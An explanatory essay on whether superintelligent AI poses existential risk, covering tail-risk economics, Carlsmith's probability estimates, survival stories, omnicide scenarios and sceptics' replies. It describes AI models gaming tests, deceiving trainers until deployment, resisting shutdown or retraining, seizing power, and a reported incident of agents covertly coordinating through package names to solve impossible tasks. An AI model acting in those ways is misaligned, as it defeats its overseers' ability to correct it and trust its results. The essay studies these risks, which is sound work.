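# Existential risk from advanced AI and the tail-risk case for precautionary investment

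## Ideas needed to follow the argument

Existential risk from advanced AI is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) lists several leaders of AI companies among those who have warned of catastrophic outcomes, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Other researchers think the danger is very small or that the warnings misdescribe it. Some economists don't take a side in that dispute, but draw on Martin Weitzman's work on climate change to argue that an enormous loss, even an unlikely one, can justify spending money or slowing AI development now. This argument is the tail-risk case, and the spending it supports is precautionary investment.

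### Four basic terms

Superintelligence means an AI system, or a group of them, that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it is better only at chess. Jones's example is a hundred million virtual Einsteins, von Neumanns and Doudnas, with more available to anyone who adds computers.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its own future. If AI systems came to run every army, power grid and government, and people could never take back control, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died and everyone lived in reasonable comfort. A terrible war from which civilisation later recovered would not be one. The boundaries of the concept are unclear. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) surveys rival definitions, which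 differ, for example, on whether to count lost potential or lost expected value. Jones avoids this problem by modelling only extinction.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. ("Aims" here means whatever results the system's behaviour keeps working towards, and implies nothing about feelings or consciousness.) For example, a coding model asked to fix a program until it passes its tests might edit the tests instead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that models now more often exploit loopholes in evaluations and distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous abilities could therefore escape notice before release.

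Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would perform about 9 × 10^25 operations in a hundred days. Training compute matters because, as Bengio and colleagues report, developers still get more capable models by using more of it. It excludes the computation a finished model uses to produce an answer, which has recently become another source of improvement.

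### Possible, likely, worth paying to prevent

Someone who calls AI an existential risk may be making any of three claims. The first is that catastrophe is possible, meaning that there is some coherent route to it and nothing known rules it out. The second is that catastrophe is likely, which is a claim about the size of p, the probability of extinction from AI over a stated period. The period matters because a p of 1% every year compounds to about 18% over twenty years, far more than a p of 1% over the whole twenty years. The third is that catastrophe is worth paying to prevent, which depends on p, the size of the loss, the cost of prevention and how much that spending would reduce the risk.

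People often argue for one of these claims and assume they have settled another. An argument that catastrophe is improbable does not refute the case for spending, because a person can put the probability of catastrophe, p, at one in two hundred and still favour heavy spending. A vivid story about how catastrophe could happen does not establish that case either, because a person can think p is high and still oppose a particular programme on the grounds that it would not lower p.

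The case for spending can also be made without appealing to the far future. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to future generations, have argued for large efforts to prevent catastrophe for those generations' sake. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on reducing catastrophic risk.

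### Expected utility and risk aversion

Utility is a number that represents how good an outcome is for somebody. The expected utility of a choice is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under expected utility theory, the best choice is the one with the highest expected utility.

Take a household that consumes 50,000 dollars' worth of goods a year and faces a 1% chance of a fire that would cut this to 10,000. The average loss is 1% of 40,000, or 400 dollars. If utility rose in step with consumption, the household would pay up to 400 dollars for full insurance and not a cent more. Most people would pay more than that, because the dollars they would lose in the fire are the ones they would most need. Economists usually capture this with a utility function that has constant relative risk aversion:

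U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

Here C is consumption and η (eta) sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. At η = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so utility is the natural logarithm of C instead. An extra dollar then adds half as much utility for a person who is twice as rich, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. At η = 2 utility is −1/C, and the extra dollar adds only a quarter as much for the richer person.

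A person with η = 2 is much more averse to risk than a person with η = 1. At η = 1, a person is indifferent to a coin toss that either doubles or halves their consumption. At η = 2, they would refuse any coin toss that might halve their consumption, however large the possible gain, because −1/C can never rise above zero, and halving consumption lowers utility by as much as infinite riches would raise it. For the household facing the fire, η = 1 raises the most it would pay for insurance from 400 dollars to about 800, and η = 2 raises it to about 1,920, nearly five times the average loss, even though the fire will probably not happen.

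Jones uses η = 2. In earlier work on whether the growth that AI might bring is worth the danger, Jones found that the answer depends heavily on η. Large gains in consumption can outweigh a grave risk of extinction when η = 1, but they justify far less risk when η is 2 or more.

At η = 2, the formula gives a negative number for every level of consumption, as if no life were worth living. Jones therefore adds a constant to it and sets the value of remaining life, which the formula does not supply, from the figures that US agencies use.

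The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality and lists four major challenges to it: infinite or unbounded value, goods that resist comparison, imprecise probabilities, and risk aversion. Unbounded value and imprecise probabilities matter most here, because the loss from extinction has no obvious upper limit and p is hard to estimate precisely.

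### The value of a statistical life

The agencies' figure is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which is the amount people pay to reduce a small risk of death divided by the size of the reduction. Suppose each of 100,000 people pays 100 dollars to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying. Together they pay 10 million dollars to prevent one death on average, so the VSL is 10 million dollars. Jones uses that round figure for the United States, though it is now somewhat low. The March 2026 update of the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a value of 14.2 million dollars for 2025, up from 9.1 million for 2012.

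For one person, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of 10 million dollars, or 100,000 dollars. That is more than a year's average output per person in the United States, which Jones gives as about 85,000 dollars. Removing the risk can be worth more than a year's output because it protects all the years a person has left, perhaps forty or more, and the 85,000 dollars arrives in each of them.

The VSL is estimated from how people trade money against small risks of death, so it is not a price at which anyone would agree to die. Applying it to a risk as large as 1% is an extrapolation, and people cannot pay more than they have. The 100,000 dollars is the most it would be worth paying to remove the risk completely. The best amount to spend is a different quantity, because it depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is worth only about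 a tenth as much.

### Thin and fat tails

All these calculations need a probability for the worst outcomes, but analysts have the fewest observations in the tail of the distribution, where those outcomes lie. The results therefore depend heavily on the shape of the curve they assume. In a thin tail, such as that of the normal distribution (the bell curve), probability falls exponentially or faster as outcomes get more extreme. In a fat tail, it falls more slowly than exponentially. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, takes the power law as the prototype of a fat tail. Under a power law with exponent 2, an outcome twice as extreme as another is about a quarter as likely, however extreme the first one is.

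| Distance above the centre | Chance of going at least that far, normal | Chance of going at least that far, power law |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units | 0.135% (1 in 741) | 4.8% (1 in 21) |
| 5 units | 0.000029% (1 in 3.5 million) | 1.9% (1 in 53) |
| 10 units | 7.6 × 10^−22 % (1 in 1.3 × 10^23) | 0.49% (1 in 203) |

The figures in the normal column come from *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?* (Dowd, Cotter and colleagues, 2008). The other column uses a Student-t distribution with tail exponent 2, for which the chance of exceeding t units is ½(1 − t/√(t² + 2)). A unit in the normal column is one standard deviation. The Student-t distribution used here has no finite standard deviation, so its unit is the scale of the curve, and the two columns are only roughly comparable. *Understanding the Improbable* (Conte and Kelly, 2021) gives a fairer comparison at a single point. The chance of a result more than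 three standard deviations above the mean is 0.13% under a normal distribution and 1.5% under a power law with exponent 3.

The best-known cases of people wrongly assuming a normal curve come from finance. In August 2007 David Viniar, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs, blamed a fund's losses on "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Dowd and colleagues calculate that, on a normal curve, one such day should happen about once in 10^135 years. Taleb's *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) reports that the partners of Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998, blamed a ten-sigma event. Taleb applies Bayes' rule to argue that an event the normal curve makes almost impossible is overwhelming evidence against using that curve.

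Fat tails also occur outside markets. Conte and Kelly report that under the normal curve that best fits US hurricane damage, only 1% of storms would cause more than $31.1 billion in damage, yet three of the last 71 storms through 2017 did. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, examined 41,000 scientific measurements of 3,200 quantities and found that disagreements of five standard deviations were up to 100,000 times more frequent than the stated uncertainties implied. This matters for any estimate of p because it suggests that even careful specialists with real data tend to understate how wrong they could be.

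Ordinary data may not be enough to tell a fat tail from a thin one. Weitzman fitted a normal curve and a power law to the same two probabilities for how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled: a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The power law gives a 1.4% chance of at least 10°C, which is 20,000 times the normal curve's 7 in ten million. Fat tails also make history a poor guide, because the next record disaster may be far larger than the last one. Weitzman used this sort of uncertainty to derive the "dismal theorem", in which the value of guarding against disaster can grow without bound.

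### Weak and strong precaution

Regulators have long had rules of thumb for acting on poorly understood risks. Under the weak precautionary principle, uncertainty is no reason for inaction. In the standard wording, from the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, "lack of full scientific certainty" does not excuse postponing cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Under the strong principle, nobody should go ahead with a risky activity until it has been shown to be safe. The usual example is a definition that some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists agreed on at the Wingspread conference in 1998. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, this definition places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity, and any threat to health or the environment is enough to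 trigger it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* applies the strong principle to AI. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Steve Bannon among the early backers, so the idea appeals to people across political lines.

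Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds the weak principle unobjectionable and the strong one useless because it forbids every course of action, including inaction. For example, long testing of a new drug protects patients from a bad medicine but also keeps a good one from people who may die waiting. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle as a way of making firms research the dangers of their own products. That is an advantage when the firms know most about the product, but it does not address the harm caused by delay. Anyone deciding whether to ban superintelligence has to weigh the delay to any cures it might find.

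Philosophers have tried to make precaution more exact with the maximin rule, under which one chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad and ignores the probabilities. Someone following the rule literally would choose an option that yields 7 or 6 over one that yields 15 or 5, even if the 5 had only a 1% chance. Stephen Gardiner therefore confines the rule to cases where nobody can know the probabilities, the rejected options have unacceptable but realistic outcomes, and people care little for gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. The last condition is the hardest to meet for superintelligence, because many people care a great deal about the health and wealth it might bring.

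The tail-risk case needs only the weak principle and a way to work out how much to spend, which the principle does not provide. Deciding when to act is also difficult. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

Those who see grave danger argue that people could not reliably control a misaligned superintelligence, and that losing control of it could be fatal. Doubters reply that such a system is a long way off, that people could contain it, or that the argument rests on a mistaken view of how AI develops. Advocates of precaution think the stakes justify spending on it now, even if the doubters are probably right. Others would accept some risk of extinction because the same technology might cure diseases and make people far richer.

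## The case that superintelligence could end human life or human control

The main argument for danger has six steps. Developers will become able to build AI systems far more capable than people. Competition will push them to do it. Their training methods will not reliably give these systems the aims they intended. Taking power from people would help achieve many unintended aims, a claim called instrumental convergence. Systems that capable could succeed in taking power. If they did, nobody could correct the mistake.

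Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, assigns probabilities to a similar chain of steps and arrives at a low overall probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), consider the central steps close to certain. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades, and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* makes the same case more briefly.

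### Why each step might hold

Unlike a computer, the human brain has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, and its neurons fire a few hundred times a second at most. Carlsmith points out that a modern computer's clock runs about ten million times faster, and that a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. So no known limit on computers would stop them from becoming more capable than the smartest human. Fast hardware is not enough, but MIRI cites games as evidence that developers can find what else is needed. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind, took three days to go from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human, without studying a single human game. The example proves less about most of science and nearly all of politics, which lack Go's exact rules and clear winners.

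Carlsmith's version of the argument concerns systems that beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion, and it does not require superintelligence. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power over people. An intelligence explosion would make matters worse, but the argument doesn't depend on one.

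Developers would probably deploy such a system despite the risk. To show why, Carlsmith imagines chimpanzees clever enough to design vaccines, win elections and plan wars. They would do these things for the right rewards, but would seize power if they saw that it would improve their lives. At first people would keep them confined. Then a pandemic would break out, or a candidate would be losing a Senate race, and somebody would ask the chimpanzees for help. People who refused to use them would lose to people who did. AI developers face the same pressure, and they have an incentive to cut corners because they keep the profit but share the risk with everyone else.

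The step about training depends on how developers make modern AI systems. They start with billions of random numbers, and an automated procedure repeatedly adjusts each one slightly towards values that make the right output more likely. Developers do not write the system's behaviour line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to growing a plant, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The procedure responds only to behaviour, so if two systems with different aims behave identically during training, it cannot favour the one the developers wanted.

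Evolution is the standard analogy for how training can give an AI unintended aims. Natural selection favoured ancestors who found energy-rich food, but it gave people a taste for sugar, and they later invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste and contains no energy. The analogy is imperfect because evolution had no engineer, whereas developers choose the training data and can try again when they dislike the result. But Carlsmith notes that punishing a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people detect. A system that understands it is in training, and whose aims reach beyond training, also has a reason to behave well until it is deployed. *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* concludes that if today's methods lead directly to powerful enough systems, disaster is likely unless developers take specific countermeasures, even if they mean well.

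Most unintended aims sound harmless, but instrumental convergence is the reason to worry about them. A system might end up working to make people press an "approve" button, or to produce some pattern that nobody has a name for. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), citing earlier work by Stephen Omohundro, observes that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, such as money, computers and electricity. A system also has a reason to stay switched on, because it can't pursue its aim after people shut it down. It has a reason to avoid being retrained towards a different aim too, because less of its current aim would then get done. A system can have these reasons without fearing death or wanting power for its own sake. MIRI gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which doesn't hate the pieces it captures but captures them because doing so helps it win.

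Instrumental convergence applies only to systems that plan, understand their situation and have aims that extend far enough into the future for power to be useful. A system that aims only to translate a paragraph has no use for money. Defenders of the argument expect developers to build systems with longer-term aims because customers will pay for them. To run a company for a year, a system has to keep working towards a result despite obstacles, and MIRI argues that people who try to stop it are another obstacle.

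Carlsmith thinks the usual comparison with industrial accidents falls short. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but a power-seeking AI system would also work against the people trying to contain it.

Whether such a system would win is a separate question. MIRI asks readers to picture, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never rest and think ten thousand times faster than people do, getting through about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would still take time, but the designers of space probes also manage without much trial and error. Carlsmith is more cautious. A power-seeking system might break into other computers, make money, hire or deceive people, copy itself or take over automated factories, but each of these could fail. A system better than any human at some things would still be far from all-powerful, and people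 would have other AI systems to help them. But humans could lose control even if no single system ruled the world, just as wild chimpanzees depend on human decisions for their survival even though no single human rules the world.

Engineers normally make a dangerous technology safe by letting it fail on a small scale and fixing what broke. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence, because nobody can test how a system would behave when it could really take over without giving it the opportunity. Carlsmith is more hopeful, because weaker systems would probably misbehave first, and people have backed away from technologies before, including human cloning and, in some countries, nuclear power. But people can recognise a problem without being able to solve it. More capable systems would also be better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch, so warnings could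 become rarer as the danger grew. Some developers might also carry on despite the warnings, much as countries kept burning fossil fuels after scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

### From premises to a probability

Carlsmith divides the argument a little differently and estimates the probability of each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows the estimates multiplied together.

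| Premise, by 2070 | Estimate | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build the systems described above | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
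| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The total of about 5% covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction, so it is not an estimate of p. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios in which one of the premises is false, such as someone deploying a system by accident.

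In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises. The original total ranged from about 1% with optimistic inputs to about 40% with pessimistic ones, and Carlsmith's best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. Carlsmith also warns that most of the people consulted were friends and colleagues who already worried about the problem.

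Some of the inputs are out of date. The 65% estimate for feasibility predates the release of ChatGPT, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own forecasts. A reader who is certain that developers will be able to build such systems by 2070, and will have strong reasons to, gets a total of 9.9%. The two 40% estimates, for whether safe systems are much harder to build and whether people would fail to stop the damage from spreading, matter more. Doubling both would raise the original total to about 21%.

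Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the same premises without looking at Carlsmith's numbers and got 3%, later corrected to about 4%, according to the Alignment Newsletter. This is weaker support than it seems, because both estimates used the same list of premises, and the choice of premises can raise or lower the result.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares are nearly certain

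If an argument needs six premises to all be true, its probability reaches 90% only if the premises average more than 98% each. MIRI's research leadership nonetheless puts the probability of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively.

*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, identifies three claims that they defend at length: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect, and every existing plan for preventing this is doomed. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". They consider when superintelligence will arrive and exactly how it would kill people to be hard calls, but they think it is an easy call that it would kill them if built with anything like present methods.

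Some proponents of this case compare a conflict between people and a superintelligence to a chess game between a human champion and the chess engine Stockfish. Nobody can predict which moves Stockfish will play, but anyone can predict that it will win. They think a superintelligence would likewise win a conflict with people, even though any detailed story of how that would happen is probably wrong.

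They are confident about a superintelligence's aims because so few aims would leave people alive. People need air, water, food and land, and a superintelligence could use the same matter and energy for other things. AI Frontiers reports their comparison with orangutans, whose forests people cut down for the land and not out of ill will. Some economists expect a superintelligence to trade with people, since even a country that is better at everything gains from trading with a less productive one. MIRI answers that people stopped "trading" with horses once they had cars, and sent the surplus horses to be made into glue.

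MIRI thinks that a superintelligence locked away from the world would be safe but useless, that attempts to fool one would probably fail, and that AI systems nobody has aligned cannot be trusted to align a more capable one. Developers would get only one try at alignment, with systems they do not understand.

If all this is right, multiplying the probabilities of six premises is a poor way to estimate the danger. That method assumes all six must hold, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares describe many routes to the same outcome, so that blocking one leaves the others open. The Stockfish comparison supports their claim that people would lose a contest with a superintelligence, but not the claim that there would be a contest. Whether there would be one depends on what training does to a system's aims. If training picks more or less blindly from all possible aims, a safe one would be a fluke. But many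 of their critics believe training narrows the choice a great deal, in which case many of the likely aims could be safe even if few of the possible ones are.

### What would have to go right

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) examines an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. It identifies four main ways in which one of these premises could turn out to be false.

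Cappelen and colleagues use the term "technical plateau" for the possibility that the science might prove too hard. They are skeptical, partly because more computing power has improved models so predictably and partly because the danger may not require superintelligence. Millions of AI systems no cleverer than people could pose that danger if they ran much of the economy and its weapons.

People might instead ban the research, an outcome called a cultural plateau. Every country and company would have to give up something valuable while trusting its rivals to do the same. An accident might persuade them, as the Hindenburg fire ended the age of airships, but cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them. Cappelen and colleagues conclude that a safety measure that prevents a moderate accident may also prevent the ban that would have saved everyone later.

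Under the alignment story, powerful AI systems exist but have no reason to destroy humanity. Indifference to humans would be enough, but indifferent systems still use resources and may resist people who try to control them. Even if one left for space and harmed no one, companies would go back to developing a version that stayed and made money.

In the last story, oversight, people detect and disable every dangerous system in time. Cappelen and colleagues ask about survival over a few thousand years, and small risks add up over such a period. If the chance of a fatal failure were only 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one would be about 5% over fifty years and about 86% over two thousand. This assumes that oversight never gets better. If the yearly risk halved every decade, the total risk would never reach 2%. Cappelen and colleagues don't expect such a smooth decline, because new abilities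 would sometimes appear before anyone knew how to control them. In reply to critics, they also doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

Humanity needs only one of the four stories to come true. The next table gives some of the combinations Cappelen and colleagues work through. Each figure is the chance that a story comes true if all the stories to its left have failed.

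| View | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Puts most hope in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Puts most hope in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is overconfident and conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that to get the risk down to 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight together a 75% chance of working if neither plateau happens.

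### How the list changes the total

In principle, listing the ways to survive gives the same risk estimate as listing the ways to fail. Catastrophe happens if all of Carlsmith's premises are true, meaning that none of the corresponding escapes works. Carlsmith rewrote the premises as six ways for things to turn out fine, with probabilities of 35%, 20%, 60%, 35%, 60% and 5%. The chance that all six fail is 5%, the same as the chance that all the premises are true.

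People rarely assign consistent probabilities to claims about the distant future. Any specific claim sounds doubtful, so a cautious reader will hesitate to give it a high probability, whether it points toward disaster or safety. Suppose a reader gives every such claim a 30% chance of being true. If disaster requires six claims to all be true, its probability is 0.3^6, or 0.07%. If any one of four claims would save humanity, the probability of disaster is 0.7^4, or 24%. The second estimate is more than 300 times the first, even though the reader has no new information.

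The number of steps on the list also affects the result. If each step has a 50% chance, a disaster that needs six steps has a probability of 1.6%, compared with 12.5% for one that needs three. Carlsmith knew of this problem and tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again came to about 5%. The second version is a useful check on the arithmetic but a weak one on the judgement, because Carlsmith already knew the first answer. The survival list has the same problem, since adding a fifth story with a 50% chance would halve every figure in the last column of the table above.

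The two approaches also have good reason to disagree because they differ in scope. Carlsmith asks about the years to 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues ask about thousands of years. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, so one would expect their total to be higher.

The choice of list also determines which side has to explain its assumptions. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on the paper, notes that people debating AI usually assume humanity will survive and ask what might go wrong, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume destruction and ask what might prevent it. They see this as an advantage because it makes optimists spell out what they are relying on. It does, but starting from the assumption of disaster doesn't make disaster more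 likely. Anyone using the survival list still needs a reason to think that powerful systems would destroy humanity if nothing stopped them, and the arguments about training and instrumental convergence are meant to supply it.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

All these estimates may be too low for another reason. Carlsmith deliberately leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power or does fatal harm without seeking power. *AI x-risk, approximately ordered by embarrassment* argues that forecasts that split one story into a chain of claims risk missing such dangers.

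In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, Critch and Tsimerman (2025) try to cover every way AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. Andrew Critch is a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. Jacob Tsimerman is a mathematician who received a Fields Medal in 2026 and immediately announced that he was moving from mathematics to AI safety (Gowers, 2026, *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*). The paper sorts the possibilities by who, if anyone, meant to kill, and tells one story for each.

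| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over work and then politics, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve |
| States | Automated defences answer each other's attacks until the war has killed almost everyone |
| Institutions | A robotics company fighting its own government releases a pathogen and keeps the vaccine |
| Individuals | A few people who want humanity dead rehearse an attack in simulated worlds until it works |
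| AI systems | AI systems seize the internet, win a war with the help of human allies, and later use the survivors as raw material |

Each scenario goes into the first row that fits, so every possible case has exactly one place, but this doesn't show how likely any row is. A scenario counts as intentional if someone meant to kill some people, even if nobody meant to kill everyone. Critch and Tsimerman's stories answer people who ask how AI could kill everyone, and they present them as possibilities that people can still avoid.

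Misuse, which covers the middle three rows, is a different problem from misalignment and can get worse as alignment improves. A system that reliably does what its user wants will help a user who wants to kill people, unless its developers have trained it to refuse. Engineered pathogens are the usual worry because a disease spreads by itself, so a small group could do damage that once took an army. AI could supply the expertise such a group lacks. Killing everyone would still be far harder than killing millions, since the disease would have to reach isolated communities and defeat every countermeasure, so a terrible pandemic that humanity survives is more likely. Cappelen and colleagues nevertheless name terrorist misuse as one of the two most obvious routes to destruction, alongside a misaligned system acting by itself. Their technical plateau would save humanity only if AI stayed too weak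 to destroy it by either route.

The outcome in the first row requires neither deliberate killing nor an AI rebellion. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts "decisive" risks, which come from one abrupt event, with "accumulative" ones, in which smaller disruptions compound until society passes a point of no return. Critch and Tsimerman cite related work by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human control over the economy, politics and culture.

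Firms and governments pay attention to people partly because they need workers, customers, soldiers and voters. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, robots come to fill all of these roles. First they answer business letters and do the laundry. Then politicians promise to follow an AI adviser, which works well, and some countries let AI systems hold office. Robots come to earn and spend most of the money, and land becomes worth more under solar panels than under wheat. By the time people protest, they no longer have the votes or the money to change anything. Some of these steps are less believable than others, especially how quickly countries grant robots legal rights. But people could lose control in much the same way even if robots had no legal rights, if owners and officials kept handing decisions to machines that made better ones.

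A gradual loss of influence would give few of the warnings that Carlsmith hopes for, because no system would have to break a rule and many of the changes would be popular. It also might not end in starvation. If people lived on in comfort but without power, the catastrophe would not increase p, and Cappelen and colleagues would count it as survival as long as people could still make most of the choices in their private lives.

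## The case that the danger is small or wrongly described

Few sceptics reject all six steps of the case for danger. Most grant that AI will become very capable but dispute what follows. Others object to the people who make the case, or to the attention it takes up.

### Slow adoption and ordinary safeguards

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the best-developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they expect it to resemble electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so and stayed under human control.

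Their argument depends on separating what a model can do from what people do with it. In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes inventing a method (language models), building a product from it (an AI code editor), early adoption by individuals, and the slow adaptation of the rest of society. A developer can double a model's test score in months, but a hospital still has to find out whether the product works on its own patients. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its maker's tests and then missed two-thirds of cases in practice. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous.

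Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. They argue that people came to dominate the planet by accumulating tools and knowledge, not because their brains grew, and that AI adds to those tools. They also argue that some tasks involve so much chance that extra intelligence hardly helps. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. To control AI, they trust methods that engineers already use, such as audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access. They think no sensible firm would give a system control of anything important before it had proved reliable at something less important.

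The psychologist Steven Pinker has a similar view of intelligence. In an objection quoted by the blogger Scott Alexander, he says that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observing it and experimenting. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes with disbelief "AI 2027", a forecast Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI system surrounds people with factories for three months and then kills almost all of them with engineered diseases. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that some later model will pass human level, and that nobody has a good reason to expect progress to stop just short of it. GPT-3 failed to add one trophy to two, and in 2022 Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome this. An internal OpenAI model has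 since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Alexander is right about how capable models can become, but their success in mathematics doesn't show that they will gain power over the physical world as quickly, because a proof needs no laboratory, licence or customers.

As of 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of slow AI adoption has held up better than their others. Most people still do recognisable jobs, and even the critical reply *AI is not normal technology* grants that they are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035. The reply also predicts that their claims about forecasting and persuasion will fail. Alexander notes that newer models are better at forecasting political events, often without special training. This counts against the forecasting claim, but it doesn't show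 that the models can beat a trained human team.

Their confidence in ordinary safeguards has held up worst. In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on a cybersecurity test in which perhaps 30–40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Cheung reports in *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* that one agent noticed it could pass messages to the others through names in a shared store of software packages. This grew into a message board with about 1,200 agents on it, and within hours they could produce the answer to any task. People now call this the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models.

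Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a test differs from use in a hospital, and that engineers improve safeguards by studying failures like this one. They could also say that a single event shouldn't settle the question. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that a disappointing release, GPT-5, had won people over to their view, since that view was never about one product. These points are fair, but the slowness of hospitals and banks to adopt AI protects people only from harms that require wide adoption, not from a system that misbehaves on its developer's own computers before anyone has adopted it.

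### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The argument that an odd aim would make an AI dangerous relies on instrumental convergence, which several researchers have tried to prove mathematically. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad explains the mathematics and what he thinks is missing.

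The "agent" in the proof is a mathematical object. It moves between states one step at a time, each state carries a reward, and the agent follows whichever plan collects the most reward in total, with later rewards counting for less by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s. R(s), the reward for s itself, is subtracted because power concerns the future. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, and the fraction in front keeps the total finite as γ approaches 1. A state is therefore powerful if it is a good starting point, on average, across the goals the agent might have.

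Turner and colleagues prove that if every option available from one state has a counterpart available from a second, then the second state has at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states. Under similar conditions, the best choice is usually to move to a state that leaves more options open. Shutdown leads only to itself, so it is usually not the best choice.

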